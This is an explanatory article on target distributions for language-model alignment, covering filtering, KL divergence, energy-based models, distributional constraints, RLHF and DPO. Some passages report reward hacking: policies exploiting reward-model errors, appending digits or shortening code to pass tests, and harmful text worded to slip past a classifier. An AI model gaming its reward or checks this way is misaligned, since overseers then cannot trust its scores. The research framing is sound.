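# Target distributions for aligning language models: distribution matching, energy-based fine-tuning and the encoding of safety

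## What is a target distribution?

In machine learning, a target distribution is a set of probabilities that a developer wants a model to reproduce. For a language model, it assigns a probability to every response the model might write. Alignment researchers use target distributions as one way to express mathematically how a model should behave after training, including goals such as "the model should be harmless".

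### From tokens to whole responses

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response that already exists, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. To write a response, a program draws one token at random according to them, appends it, runs the model again and draws the next, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

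π(y) = π(y₁) × π(y₂ | y₁) × … × π(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here T is the number of tokens, including the end marker. Each probability is also conditioned on the prompt, but most authors leave it out of the notation. If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the response has probability 0.10. Because the probabilities at each step sum to one over the vocabulary, the products sum to one over all finished responses, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out. So a language model is a probability distribution over texts, even though it computes probabilities for only one token at a time.

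Developers make such a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters on a very large collection of text so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The resulting base model, written a(y), imitates its sources. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that internet text contains insults, falsehoods, social bias and people's private details, which a faithful imitator will reproduce. Fine-tuning is further training that changes this behaviour, either on selected examples or against a score. The model being fine-tuned is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and its distribution is written π(y).

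A target distribution specifies how probable each of a model's responses should be after fine-tuning, rather than picking out a single best response. If training only maximises a reward, the optimal model puts all its probability on the one text with the highest reward and writes nothing else. Korbak argues that nobody would want this, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the text really was the best one. A model that keeps a spread of responses also gives some indication of how uncertain it is. In addition, some of a developer's goals may concern the distribution itself. If a developer wants half of the people in a model's stories to be women, for example, no single story can satisfy or violate the request.

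### Five possible responses

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes a toy case in which the model can give only five responses to a prompt, and a yes-or-no test accepts the first three.

| Response | Base model a(y) | Harmless? | Filtered model p*(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | yes | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | yes | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.18 | yes | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.25 | no | 0 |
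| 5 | 0.25 | no | 0 |

Dymetman uses the label "valid" rather than "harmless", and he writes about verifiers that mark a model's reasoning as correct or incorrect. The arithmetic is the same whatever the label means.

The last column shows the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on the response passing the test. Responses 4 and 5 fail, so their probabilities become zero. The other three probabilities sum to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 makes them sum to one. This preserves their ratios, so response 2 is still 2.2 times as likely as response 1. Among all distributions that never produce a failing response, the filtered model is the closest to the base model.

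### Closeness in two directions

"Closest" needs a measure. Nearly all of this literature uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses. In words: draw responses from p, note how many times likelier each one is under p than under q, and average the logarithms. The result is zero if the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

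Every response that the filtered model can give is twice as likely as it was under the base model, so every logarithm is ln 2 and KL(p*‖a) = ln 2, or about 0.69. More generally, the value is −ln A, where A is the share of the base model's probability that passes the test. If the base model is already harmless 99% of the time, KL(p*‖a) is only about 0.01, even though the base model does harm once in a hundred responses and the filtered model never does.

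Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite. KL(a‖p*) averages over responses from the base model, half of which are responses 4 and 5, and for each of those two the formula divides 0.25 by zero.

With a target p and a policy π, the forward KL is KL(p‖π) and the reverse KL is KL(π‖p). Two further policies from Dymetman's toy case bring out the contrast. One always gives response 1. The other, which could be described as leaky, keeps the filtered model's proportions for 93% of its responses and spends the other 7% on responses 4 and 5. Taking the filtered model as the target, the formula gives:

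| Policy | Harmful responses | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.69 | infinite |
| Leaky policy | 7% | 0.07 | infinite |
| Response 1 only | 0% | infinite | 1.61 |

Forward KL is close to zero for the leaky policy but infinite for the repetitive one, which can never produce responses 2 and 3. Reverse KL gives the opposite ranking. It is infinite for any policy that can produce a harmful response, including the leaky one, but only 1.61 for the repetitive policy.

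Dymetman explains why reverse KL to the filtered model can't guide training, though it might seem the right choice for safety. An ordinary language model gives every token, and therefore every harmful text, a probability above zero. Because the filtered model gives harmful texts zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite however good the language model is, and training can't use it to tell a better model from a worse one. Methods that use reverse KL therefore aim at a softer target, in which failing responses keep some probability.

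Pretraining minimises the forward KL divergence, from the training text to the model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model would incur an infinite penalty if it gave zero probability to any text in the collection, so it has to keep some probability everywhere the data have some. Base models readily produce bad text, such as insults, because their target distribution includes it.

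### Scores that are not yet probabilities

The filtered model came from multiplying each base probability by 1 or 0 and then dividing by the total. Before the division the numbers were 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0 and 0. These are scores: they say how the responses compare, but they do not sum to one. A distribution specified in this way, by a non-negative score P(y) for each text, is an energy-based model. To turn it into probabilities one divides by the partition function Z:

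p(y) = P(y) / Z, with Z = Σ P(y)

The term "energy" comes from physics. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) writes the score as exp(−E(y)), where E is the energy, so low energy means high probability. For text, working with the score directly is simpler and allows a score of exactly zero.

Energy-based models are convenient because almost anything can serve as the score. A developer can define a target by multiplying the base model's probability by a classifier's output, or by some function of a reward, without working out how a model would write such text token by token. The product only needs a sum over all sequences, Z, that is finite and above zero. Z is hard to compute for real text because it has a term for every possible sequence, compared with five in the toy case. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), for example, uses a vocabulary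 of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which makes 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸.

An ordinary language model also normalises its probabilities, but one token at a time. Each step sums only over the vocabulary, so a 40-token sequence requires about two million terms in all. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares normalising step by step to paying a debt in instalments, and normalising all at once to paying the same debt in one balloon payment.

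Two responses can be compared without knowing the total, Z. If P(y) is twice P(y′), then y is twice as likely as y′. But P does not directly give the next-token probabilities needed to write a response. Suppose that responses 1 and 4 in the toy case begin with "Sure" and the other three with "Well". The base model opens with "Sure" 35% of the time. The filtered model must do so 20% of the time because, of those two, only response 1 passes the test. Calculating that figure requires knowing how every continuation of "Sure" fares in the test. Dai and Du give the general rule. The target's probability for the next token is the base model's probability for it, multiplied by the chance that the base model finishes acceptably after that token and divided by the same chance before it. For "Sure" this is 0.35 × (0.286 / 0.50) = 0.20. With real text, each of those chances is a sum over all possible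 continuations, so the difficulty of computing Z recurs at every token.

How hard it is to compute Z depends on the target. For a filter, Z is the probability that a response from the base model passes the test, so it can be estimated from the fraction of sampled responses that pass. Drawing from the base model until a response passes gives a sample from the filtered model. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is two in the toy case and a million if one response in a million passes. For more general targets, Lin and McCarthy (2022) proved in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* that, for sufficiently expressive families of scores, no algorithm, not even a randomised one, can guarantee an estimate of Z to within any fixed factor. Their proof builds a score whose Z depends on whether a given computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can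 decide for all programs. That construction is contrived, and Z is much easier to estimate for a filter on a base model because it is a probability, which sampling can estimate to within any chosen margin. When Z is very small, though, that margin may be larger than Z itself.

A second limit is that the policy may be unable to reproduce the target exactly, whatever its parameters. This is called misspecification, and Dymetman regards it as the normal case. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) showed that some distributions have next-token probabilities too hard for any standard language model to compute, no matter how much data and computing power go into its training. Dymetman notes that filtered models can be among these distributions, even when the test is simple.

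### Two choices

Every method of fine-tuning by distribution matching therefore involves two decisions. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) describe these as how to construct the target and how to approximate it. Constructing the target means expressing what people want as a probability distribution. Approximating it means finding a way to sample from something close to that distribution, either by training a policy or by intervening while the base model generates text, as in the draw-until-it-passes procedure. Korbak also calls these two parts "modelling" and "inference".

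The division is useful because familiar methods combine the two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of turning people's judgements into a fine-tuned chatbot, developers maximise a reward subject to a penalty for leaving the base model. This implicitly sets a target, the best possible policy, which Tan and Hong (2025), among others, state is an energy-based model built on the base model (*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*). Training approaches this target in reverse KL. A simpler method samples responses from the base model, discards those that fail a test and trains on the rest. Dai and Du show that this amounts to minimising the forward KL to the filtered model. They also show that the target of reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward approaches the same filtered model as the penalty shrinks towards zero, although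 training uses the reverse KL.

Go and colleagues observe that if the policy can match its target exactly, minimizing any sensible divergence leads to the target. If it can't, different divergences can lead to quite different models. So when a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the fault may be in the target or in how well the policy approximates it. The leaky policy above approximates its target poorly, because the target contains no harmful responses and the policy still gives some, so better training would help.

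A failure in the target is harder to see, because none of the quantities defined so far would show it. Suppose response 3 is in fact harmful but worded so that the classifier passes it. The filtered model is unchanged, Z is still 0.50 and the divergence from the base model is still ln 2. Filtering still reduces the true share of harmful responses from 68% to 36%, but it doubles the probability of response 3, from 0.18 to 0.36, and a policy that matched the target perfectly would reproduce that doubling.

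A target distribution can be defined exactly by a score, but that score may not measure the property people want. Korbak's thesis contains an accidental example. To define a model that never curses, it multiplies the base model by a label b(x), but mistakenly sets b(x) to 1 for texts that contain a curse. The surrounding prose makes the intention clear, but the formula as written defines a model that curses in every response, which is an equally well-formed target distribution.

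## How is a desired property turned into a target?

A filter can express a yes-or-no test on each response, but not a requirement on the whole collection of responses, such as "half of the biographies should be about women". *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) handles both kinds of requirement in one framework, Generation with Distributional Control.

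The developer first picks one or more features. A feature φ(y) gives each response y a number, such as 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 if it isn't. For each feature, the developer then chooses a desired moment μ̄, the average value the feature should have over all the model's responses. Many distributions have the right averages, including some that only repeat a handful of sentences. The target is the distribution p that has the smallest KL divergence from the base model a, KL(p‖a), while matching the desired averages. It therefore changes the base model as little as possible and keeps its fluency and variety. Khalifa and colleagues present this as a generalisation of the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 for choosing the least specific distribution that agrees with known averages.

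### Yes-or-no constraints

If the feature is a yes-or-no test b(y) and the desired moment is 1, every response has to pass. The target is then the filtered model, p*(y) = a(y)·b(y)/A, where A is the share of base responses that pass. The proof that no compliant distribution lies closer to the base model is short. Let c be any distribution that never produces a failing response. On passing responses a(y) = A·p*(y), so

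KL(c‖a) = Σ c(y) · ln( c(y) / (A·p*(y)) ) = KL(c‖p*) − ln A

The term −ln A is the same for every c. The other term, KL(c‖p*), is never negative and equals zero only when c is the filtered model. The filtered model is therefore the unique closest point, which information theorists call the I-projection of the base model onto the set of compliant distributions.

The equation also splits any other compliant model's divergence from the base model into a necessary and an unnecessary part. In the five-response toy case, the policy that always gives response 1 has a divergence of ln(1/0.10) = 2.30 from the base model. Never failing the test requires 0.69 of this, and the remaining 1.61 comes from dropping responses 2 and 3.

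### Desired averages

When the desired moment lies strictly between the feature's lowest and highest values, the target takes an exponential form:

p(y) = a(y) · exp(λφ(y)) / Z

The number λ sets how strongly the target favours the feature. Suppose 10% of the base model's biographies are about women and the developer wants 50%. The tilt multiplies the score of each biography of a woman by e^λ and leaves the others unchanged, so the two groups have total scores of 0.1·e^λ and 0.9. The share is 50% when these totals are equal, which requires e^λ = 9, or λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Z is then 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Each biography of a woman becomes five times as likely (9/1.8), and every other biography becomes a little over half as likely (1/1.8). Relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

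The same argument as before shows that this is the smallest possible change. For any distribution c that also has the desired moment μ̄,

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + λμ̄ − ln Z

and the last two terms do not depend on c. In the example they come to 0.51, compared with 2.30 for a model that writes only about women. As the desired share approaches 100%, λ grows without limit and the tilted distribution approaches the filter.

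With a single yes-or-no feature and a known base rate, λ can be calculated directly. With several features, or with a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1, Khalifa and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling. They sample texts from the base model, weight each text y by exp(λφ(y)) so that the sample imitates the target distribution, and take the weighted average of the feature as an estimate of the target's moment. If 100 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women, the estimate is 100e^λ / (100e^λ + 900), and a program can adjust λ until this equals 0.5 without generating any more text. In *disco*, a software library for these methods, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) give the gradient for each adjustment as the target's current moment minus the desired one, so λ falls when the feature is too common and rises when it is too rare.

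The fit is approximate. Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples and stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01. With a single constraint, this tolerance allows an error of up to ten percentage points, so a target meant to contain 50% women might contain only 40% before any training begins.

### Several constraints at once

To combine yes-or-no tests, a developer multiplies them, so a response keeps its score only if it passes all of them. To combine desired averages, the developer multiplies each feature by its own λ and adds the results in the exponent. A target can also include both kinds of requirement. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) gives the example of a model that writes biographies only of scientists, half of them women.

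The λs have to be fitted jointly, because changing how often one feature appears usually changes how often others do. For example, a base model might write half its biographies about artists and half about scientists, with women making up 16% of the artists and 4% of the scientists, or 10% overall.

| Target | Women among artists | Women among scientists | Artists among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 4% | 50% |
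| Half women | 63% | 27% | 63% |
| Half women and half artists | 68% | 32% | 50% |

Tilting by ln 9 brings women to half of the total, but it also increases the number of artists, because most of the women the base model writes about are artists. A second constraint corrects this. In an appendix, Khalifa and colleagues write that a developer who adds a constraint can reuse the earlier λs directly. They prove a slightly weaker claim, that the earlier target is a valid starting point for computing the new one. In this example, the λ for women has to rise from ln 9 to about ln 11.2.

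In the last row, both totals are exactly balanced, yet women are still twice as common among artists as among scientists. The tilt changes the base model only as far as the listed averages require, so it keeps the association between gender and profession. Removing that association requires another feature, such as "is about a woman scientist", with a desired moment of 25%.

Some requests conflict, such as two tests that no text can pass together. Every response then scores zero, so Z is zero and there is no distribution. Desired averages can also conflict. If no biography counts as both science and art, a developer can't have 60% of each, and the fitting procedure keeps raising the λs without bringing the error below its threshold. The theorem that Khalifa and colleagues rely on assumes that at least one distribution meets all the constraints. It doesn't specify which constraint to relax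 if none does, so the developer has to choose one and relax it by hand.

A request may also be consistent but very far from what the base model does. The target still exists, and its divergence from the base model, −ln A for a filter, grows only slowly as A shrinks, but examples that satisfy the request become hard to find. Khalifa and colleagues report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses the word "Wikileaks" in 8 of every 100,000 samples, while Go and colleagues give 8 in a million. A batch of 20,000 samples would contain one or two such texts at the first rate and most likely none at the second. If the batch contains none, the estimated moment is zero whatever the value of λ, and fitting can't start. If it contains only one, reweighting treats that text as representative of everything the target should contain.

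### What a score for one response can express

A filter suits properties that every response must have, such as compiling as a program or containing no curse words. A tilt suits shares and averages across responses. It can also set the variance of a feature φ, by fixing the averages of both φ and φ², and control how often two features occur together, by fixing the average of their product.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, argue that a reward can't define a distributional constraint because it scores one sequence at a time. Their first theorem suggests a qualification. It states that maximising a reward r(y), with a penalty of weight β for leaving the base model, leads to the target a(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. So a reward of β·ln 9 for every biography of a woman produces the half-and-half target above.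 But nobody could find the value ln 9 by judging biographies one at a time, because it depends on how often the base model already writes about women. If that were 30% of the time, the same reward would give 79%. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only about women.

Other properties depend on several responses jointly, and neither form can express them. For example, a developer may want two answers to the same question to rarely be near-copies. How often near-copies occur depends on products p(y)·p(y′), so it isn't the average of any function of a single response. The same holds when someone spreads dangerous instructions over several answers, each harmless alone. A developer could treat ten responses as one long text and filter that, but in the resulting target the ten responses depend on each other, and a model that writes each answer independently can't reproduce that dependence.

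### One target for each prompt

So far the base model has written without a prompt. Most uses of language models involve one, and what counts as acceptable depends on it: a summary is faithful only to a particular document. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore define a separate target for every prompt x:

p_x(y) = a(y|x) · b(y, x) / Z_x

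One policy must then approximate all of these targets, on average over a collection of prompts. Each prompt x has its own partition function Z_x, which is the rate at which the base model passes the test on that prompt. Each prompt also needs at least one acceptable response. When Korbak and colleagues replaced the separate Z_x values with a single average, training became less stable and results got worse, especially for summaries, where pass rates vary widely between documents.

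They left conditional targets with desired averages to later work, and *disco* added them. Kruszewski and colleagues fit a single λ for all prompts, so that the average over prompts and responses together has the desired value. That average can be correct even when the averages for individual prompts are far off. Suppose the desired share of women is 50%, and half the prompts are about nurses and half about engineers. If the base model makes 90% of nurses and 10% of engineers women, the overall share is already 50%, so the fitted λ is zero and the stereotype remains. Balancing each occupation requires a separate desired value and λ for each one.

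### Early experiments on small models

The first experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, so they are early evidence about very weak models. Khalifa and colleagues began with 17 yes-or-no constraints. Nine required the text to contain a particular word, four required any word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to assign the text a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait". They trained the policies with a form of distributional policy gradient, which reduces the forward KL to the target.

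Compliance rose steadily, though the average was still below 100% when training stopped. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the base model achieved slightly higher compliance but produced much less varied text. Under the "very positive" constraint, 4,418 of its 10,000 samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were copies of a second sentence. Reinforcement learning without the penalty produced phrases like "high quality performance high quality performance".

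Khalifa and colleagues also compared sentiment control with two earlier systems, using 100 continuations of each of five short openings. When the aim was positive text, their policy produced it 56% of the time. The figure was 52% for PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activity during generation, and 28% for CTRL, a model about 14 times larger that responds to control codes. For negative text, the figures were 51%, 14% and 16%. With more cautious sampling, CTRL reached 78% for positive text and 44% for negative, so the ranking on positive text depends on the sampling settings.

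To find out why compliance stopped short of 100%, they collected about 4,600 base-model samples containing the word "amazing" and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. These were true samples from the target, the base model filtered for that word, so the usual difficulty of sampling from it didn't arise. Even so, when the model predicted held-out samples best, only 56% of its outputs contained the word, and further training amounted to memorising the examples. Kruszewski and colleagues later reached 57% with distributional policy gradient. Adding a sampling step that discarded nine in ten outputs raised this to 100%, with a divergence from the target close to zero, so the shortfall came from the trained policy rather than the target.

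For distributional constraints, Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the resulting model's biographies were about women, although women account for about 18.6% of the biographies on English Wikipedia. With a target of 50%, training raised the share to about 36%. Four further experiments also required every biography to come from one professional field:

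| Required field | Field before | Field after | Women after (desired: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Compliance was lower for fields that were rarer in the base model's output, and science, by far the rarest, did worst on both counts. In another experiment, the targets were 40% science, 40% art, 10% business and 10% sports. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from 10% to 31.6%, while business and sports ended close to their targets. Most base-model biographies match none of the four fields, but the targets add up to 100%, so unless many biographies count towards two fields, a distribution can meet them only if every biography matches one.

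All these percentages measure how often texts satisfy simple rules. A biography counted as being about a woman based on its share of female pronouns, and as being about science if it contained any word from a list that includes "student". One generated text introduces "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then calls this person "he". The pronoun rule ignores the opening description, so a target built on that rule ignores it too.

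Go and colleagues applied the method to how favourably GPT-2 writes about religious groups. A classifier of "regard" gave continuations about Muslims an average score of 0.385 and those about Christians 0.568. They set 0.568 as the desired moment for Muslims. After training, the ratio between the two groups' scores rose from 0.677 to 0.801 on average, closing a little over a third of the gap.

Prompt-specific filters also worked on small models. Korbak and colleagues required a translation model to write numbers as digits, so that "two" becomes "2" in the French. The share of compliant translations rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. A model trained with plain reward maximisation passed the same test by appending all the digits to the end of each translation. In a second task, the share of generated Python functions that compiled rose from around 40% to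 around 65%. With reward maximisation, the model learned to write shorter functions, which offer fewer chances for error. In both tasks, the target's built-in penalty for departing from the base model prevented a shortcut that the test alone would have allowed.

### Distributional targets in 2026

More recent models still have trouble with proportions. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 39 British and American occupations. They asked questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" in 100 wordings per occupation and compared the answers with a desired distribution. For gender, this was either the real workforce's split or an even one, and for race and sentiment it was always even. The table gives the average gap between desired and observed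 shares over all six tasks. With two genders and an even target, the largest possible gap is 0.5, which occurs when every answer for an occupation names the same gender.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Percentages stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| Fine-tuning on answers in the desired mix | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
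| DPO | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Stating the percentages in the prompt increased the average error in all four models, although it helped somewhat with race. Each run is separate, so a model can't adjust for its earlier answers and has to randomise in the right proportions every time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, had a larger average error than the stated percentages in three of the four models. On even gender targets, its error was exactly 0.500 in every model. Jiang and colleagues explain that DPO pushes a model towards a single best response. This can't be the full explanation, because their training pairs for the even targets preferred "male" and "female" equally often. On such balanced pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the two answers keep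 the probability ratio they had in the reference model. The collapse therefore looks like a failure of training rather than the result that minimizes the loss. Their own method also gave unstable results when they used a DPO loss in it, which supports this interpretation.

Fine-tuning on answers mixed in the desired proportions is the simplest form of distribution matching, since it trains on samples from the target, and it cut the error by roughly half or more. The steering-token method, proposed by Jiang and colleagues, makes the choice explicit by having the model produce a special token that stands for an attribute before it writes the answer. One part of the loss is the forward KL between the desired shares and the probabilities of these tokens, which can be computed exactly because there are only two to five of them. A second part trains the model to write text that agrees with the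 token.

This worked much less well for stories. Jiang and colleagues asked for stories about a day in the life of a worker and had another model judge the character's gender. With steering tokens, the error on even targets was between 0.31 and 0.38, almost the same as with no intervention. An error of 0.35 means that, on average, 85% of an occupation's stories feature the same gender. No other method did consistently better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models' associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. The emotional tone of the stories was easier to control, and in the best case the error fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

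## What target does reinforcement learning from human feedback aim at?

The methods in the last section start from an explicit target, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements, and its target follows from the training objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then have the fine-tuned model write pairs of responses to the same prompts, ask people which of each pair they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these preferences. Finally, they train a policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the fine-tuned model, which is the base model a in what follows.

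To turn preferences into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers y to y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If y's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

### From a reward to a distribution

In the final phase, developers maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖a)

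where E_π is an average over the policy's responses. KL is itself an average over those responses, so both terms fit into one:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β·ln( π(y)/a(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β·ln e^(r(y)/β), which allows it to move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·E_π[ ln( π(y) / (a(y)·e^(r(y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is the tilted distribution's score before normalisation, so it equals Z·p(y). Therefore

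J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖p)

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Maximising J over any set of policies, including those a particular network can represent, is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. The highest possible value of J is β·ln Z, and Tan and Hong note that a policy falls short of it by exactly β·KL(π‖p).

In the five-response toy case, suppose a harmless response earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0. With β = 0.5, the policies from the first section score as follows.

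| Policy | Average reward | KL from base model | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Leaky policy | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Response 1 only | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The leaky policy, which gives harmful responses 7% of the time, scores higher than the filtered model, which never gives them. This is because, at this β, removing the remaining harmful responses increases the KL penalty by more than it increases the reward.

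Korbak and colleagues observe that a developer does not choose this target directly, as they would when specifying a gender balance. The target depends on the reward and on β, a setting with no clear meaning of its own.

### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the formula a statistical interpretation. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the evidence, and normalises the result to get a posterior. Here the base model is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) is the measure of fit, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Training a policy to minimise its reverse KL divergence from this posterior is then variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is hard to compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which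 applies the result to black-box agents, notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference.

This interpretation gives β a meaning when the reward is 1 or 0. Each harmless response gains a factor of e^(1/β) over each harmful one, so the odds of a harmless response are the base model's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). In the toy case the base odds are 1 to 1. With β = 1 they become 2.7 to 1, or a harmless share of 73.1%. The share is 88.1% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. Taking logarithms gives the rule that Dymetman derives for choosing β:

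1/β = logit(desired share) − logit(base share)

where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). He recommends that developers specify the desired share and calculate β from it, because the same β has very different effects on different base models.

| Base model's harmless share | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 | Target at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 45.1% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
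| 90% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

The rows could also describe three prompts given to one model. Developers normally use a single β for all prompts, so the target is most often harmful on the prompts where the base model is most often harmful.

In RLHF, the developer sets the strength of the evidence through β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian statistics it comes from a model of how the data arose. The evidence in RLHF is also noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. They add that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want, and that a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

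### The same target without computing Z

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts by solving the tilted formula for the reward:

r(y) = β·ln( p(y)/a(y) ) + β·ln Z

For a single response this is no help, because Z is unknown. The Bradley–Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β·ln Z, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy π in place of p and minimise

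−ln σ( β·ln( π(y_w)/a(y_w) ) − β·ln( π(y_l)/a(y_l) ) )

averaged over the data, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

Suppose people prefer response 2 to response 4 in 73.1% of comparisons, which implies a reward difference of 1. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.22 and 0.25, a ratio of 0.88. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the policy's ratio is 0.88·e² ≈ 6.5, which is also their ratio in the tilted distribution.

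Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate without this weighting. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than standard RLHF and matched or outperformed it in summarisation and dialogue.

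*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model. DPO's target does include this constraint, but its loss measures departure from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. If a policy halves the probability of both responses in a pair, the loss for that pair stays the same, and the freed probability can go to responses outside the dataset. A policy can therefore fit the preferences well and still be far from the target.

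Preferences also don't fully determine the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the target. If all the likely responses to a prompt are harmful, comparing them can show which is least bad, but not that none is acceptable.

### What happens without the penalty

When β is zero, the objective is just the average reward. With a yes-or-no reward, every policy that always passes the test earns the maximum of 1, so the objective provides no basis for choosing among them. In the toy case, these policies include the filtered model, a policy that only ever gives response 1, and every other mixture of the three harmless responses.

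With any penalty above zero, the tilted distribution is the only optimum, and it converges to the filtered model as β → 0. Dymetman proves that the probability of each response converges and that the forward KL, KL(p*‖p), falls to zero. In the toy case this KL is 0.31 at β = 1, 0.13 at β = 0.5 and 0.007 at β = 0.2. The reverse KL is infinite at every β above zero, as it is for any policy that can produce a harmful response. The theorem describes the target, and a policy that can't reproduce the target may still collapse onto a few responses when β is small.

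Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that RLHF owes its success to matching a distribution rather than to maximising reward. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL penalty, while distribution matching works well without reinforcement learning. However, Dymetman notes that some developers now omit the KL penalty when training models to reason because they consider it too conservative.

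One reason this can work is that the result also depends on the route training takes. Tan and Hong analyse an idealised form of training in which every response's probability can change freely and the policy follows the natural gradient, the direction that raises J fastest for a given change in the distribution. After time t, the policy is

π_t(y) = a(y)·exp( s·r(y) ) / Z_t, with s = (1 − e^(−βt))/β

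The tilt s starts at zero and rises towards 1/β, so the policy passes through every weaker tilt on its way to the target. Without a penalty, s equals t, and with a yes-or-no reward the policy approaches the filtered model. It does so even though the filtered model scores no higher under the objective than a policy that always repeats a single accepted answer.

In this idealised setting, stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. An unpenalised run stopped at t = 2 gives the same distribution as a run with β = 0.5 trained to convergence. This fits an observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a given KL. According to the same work, a penalty gives a higher reward-model score at that KL but doesn't improve what the score is supposed to measure.

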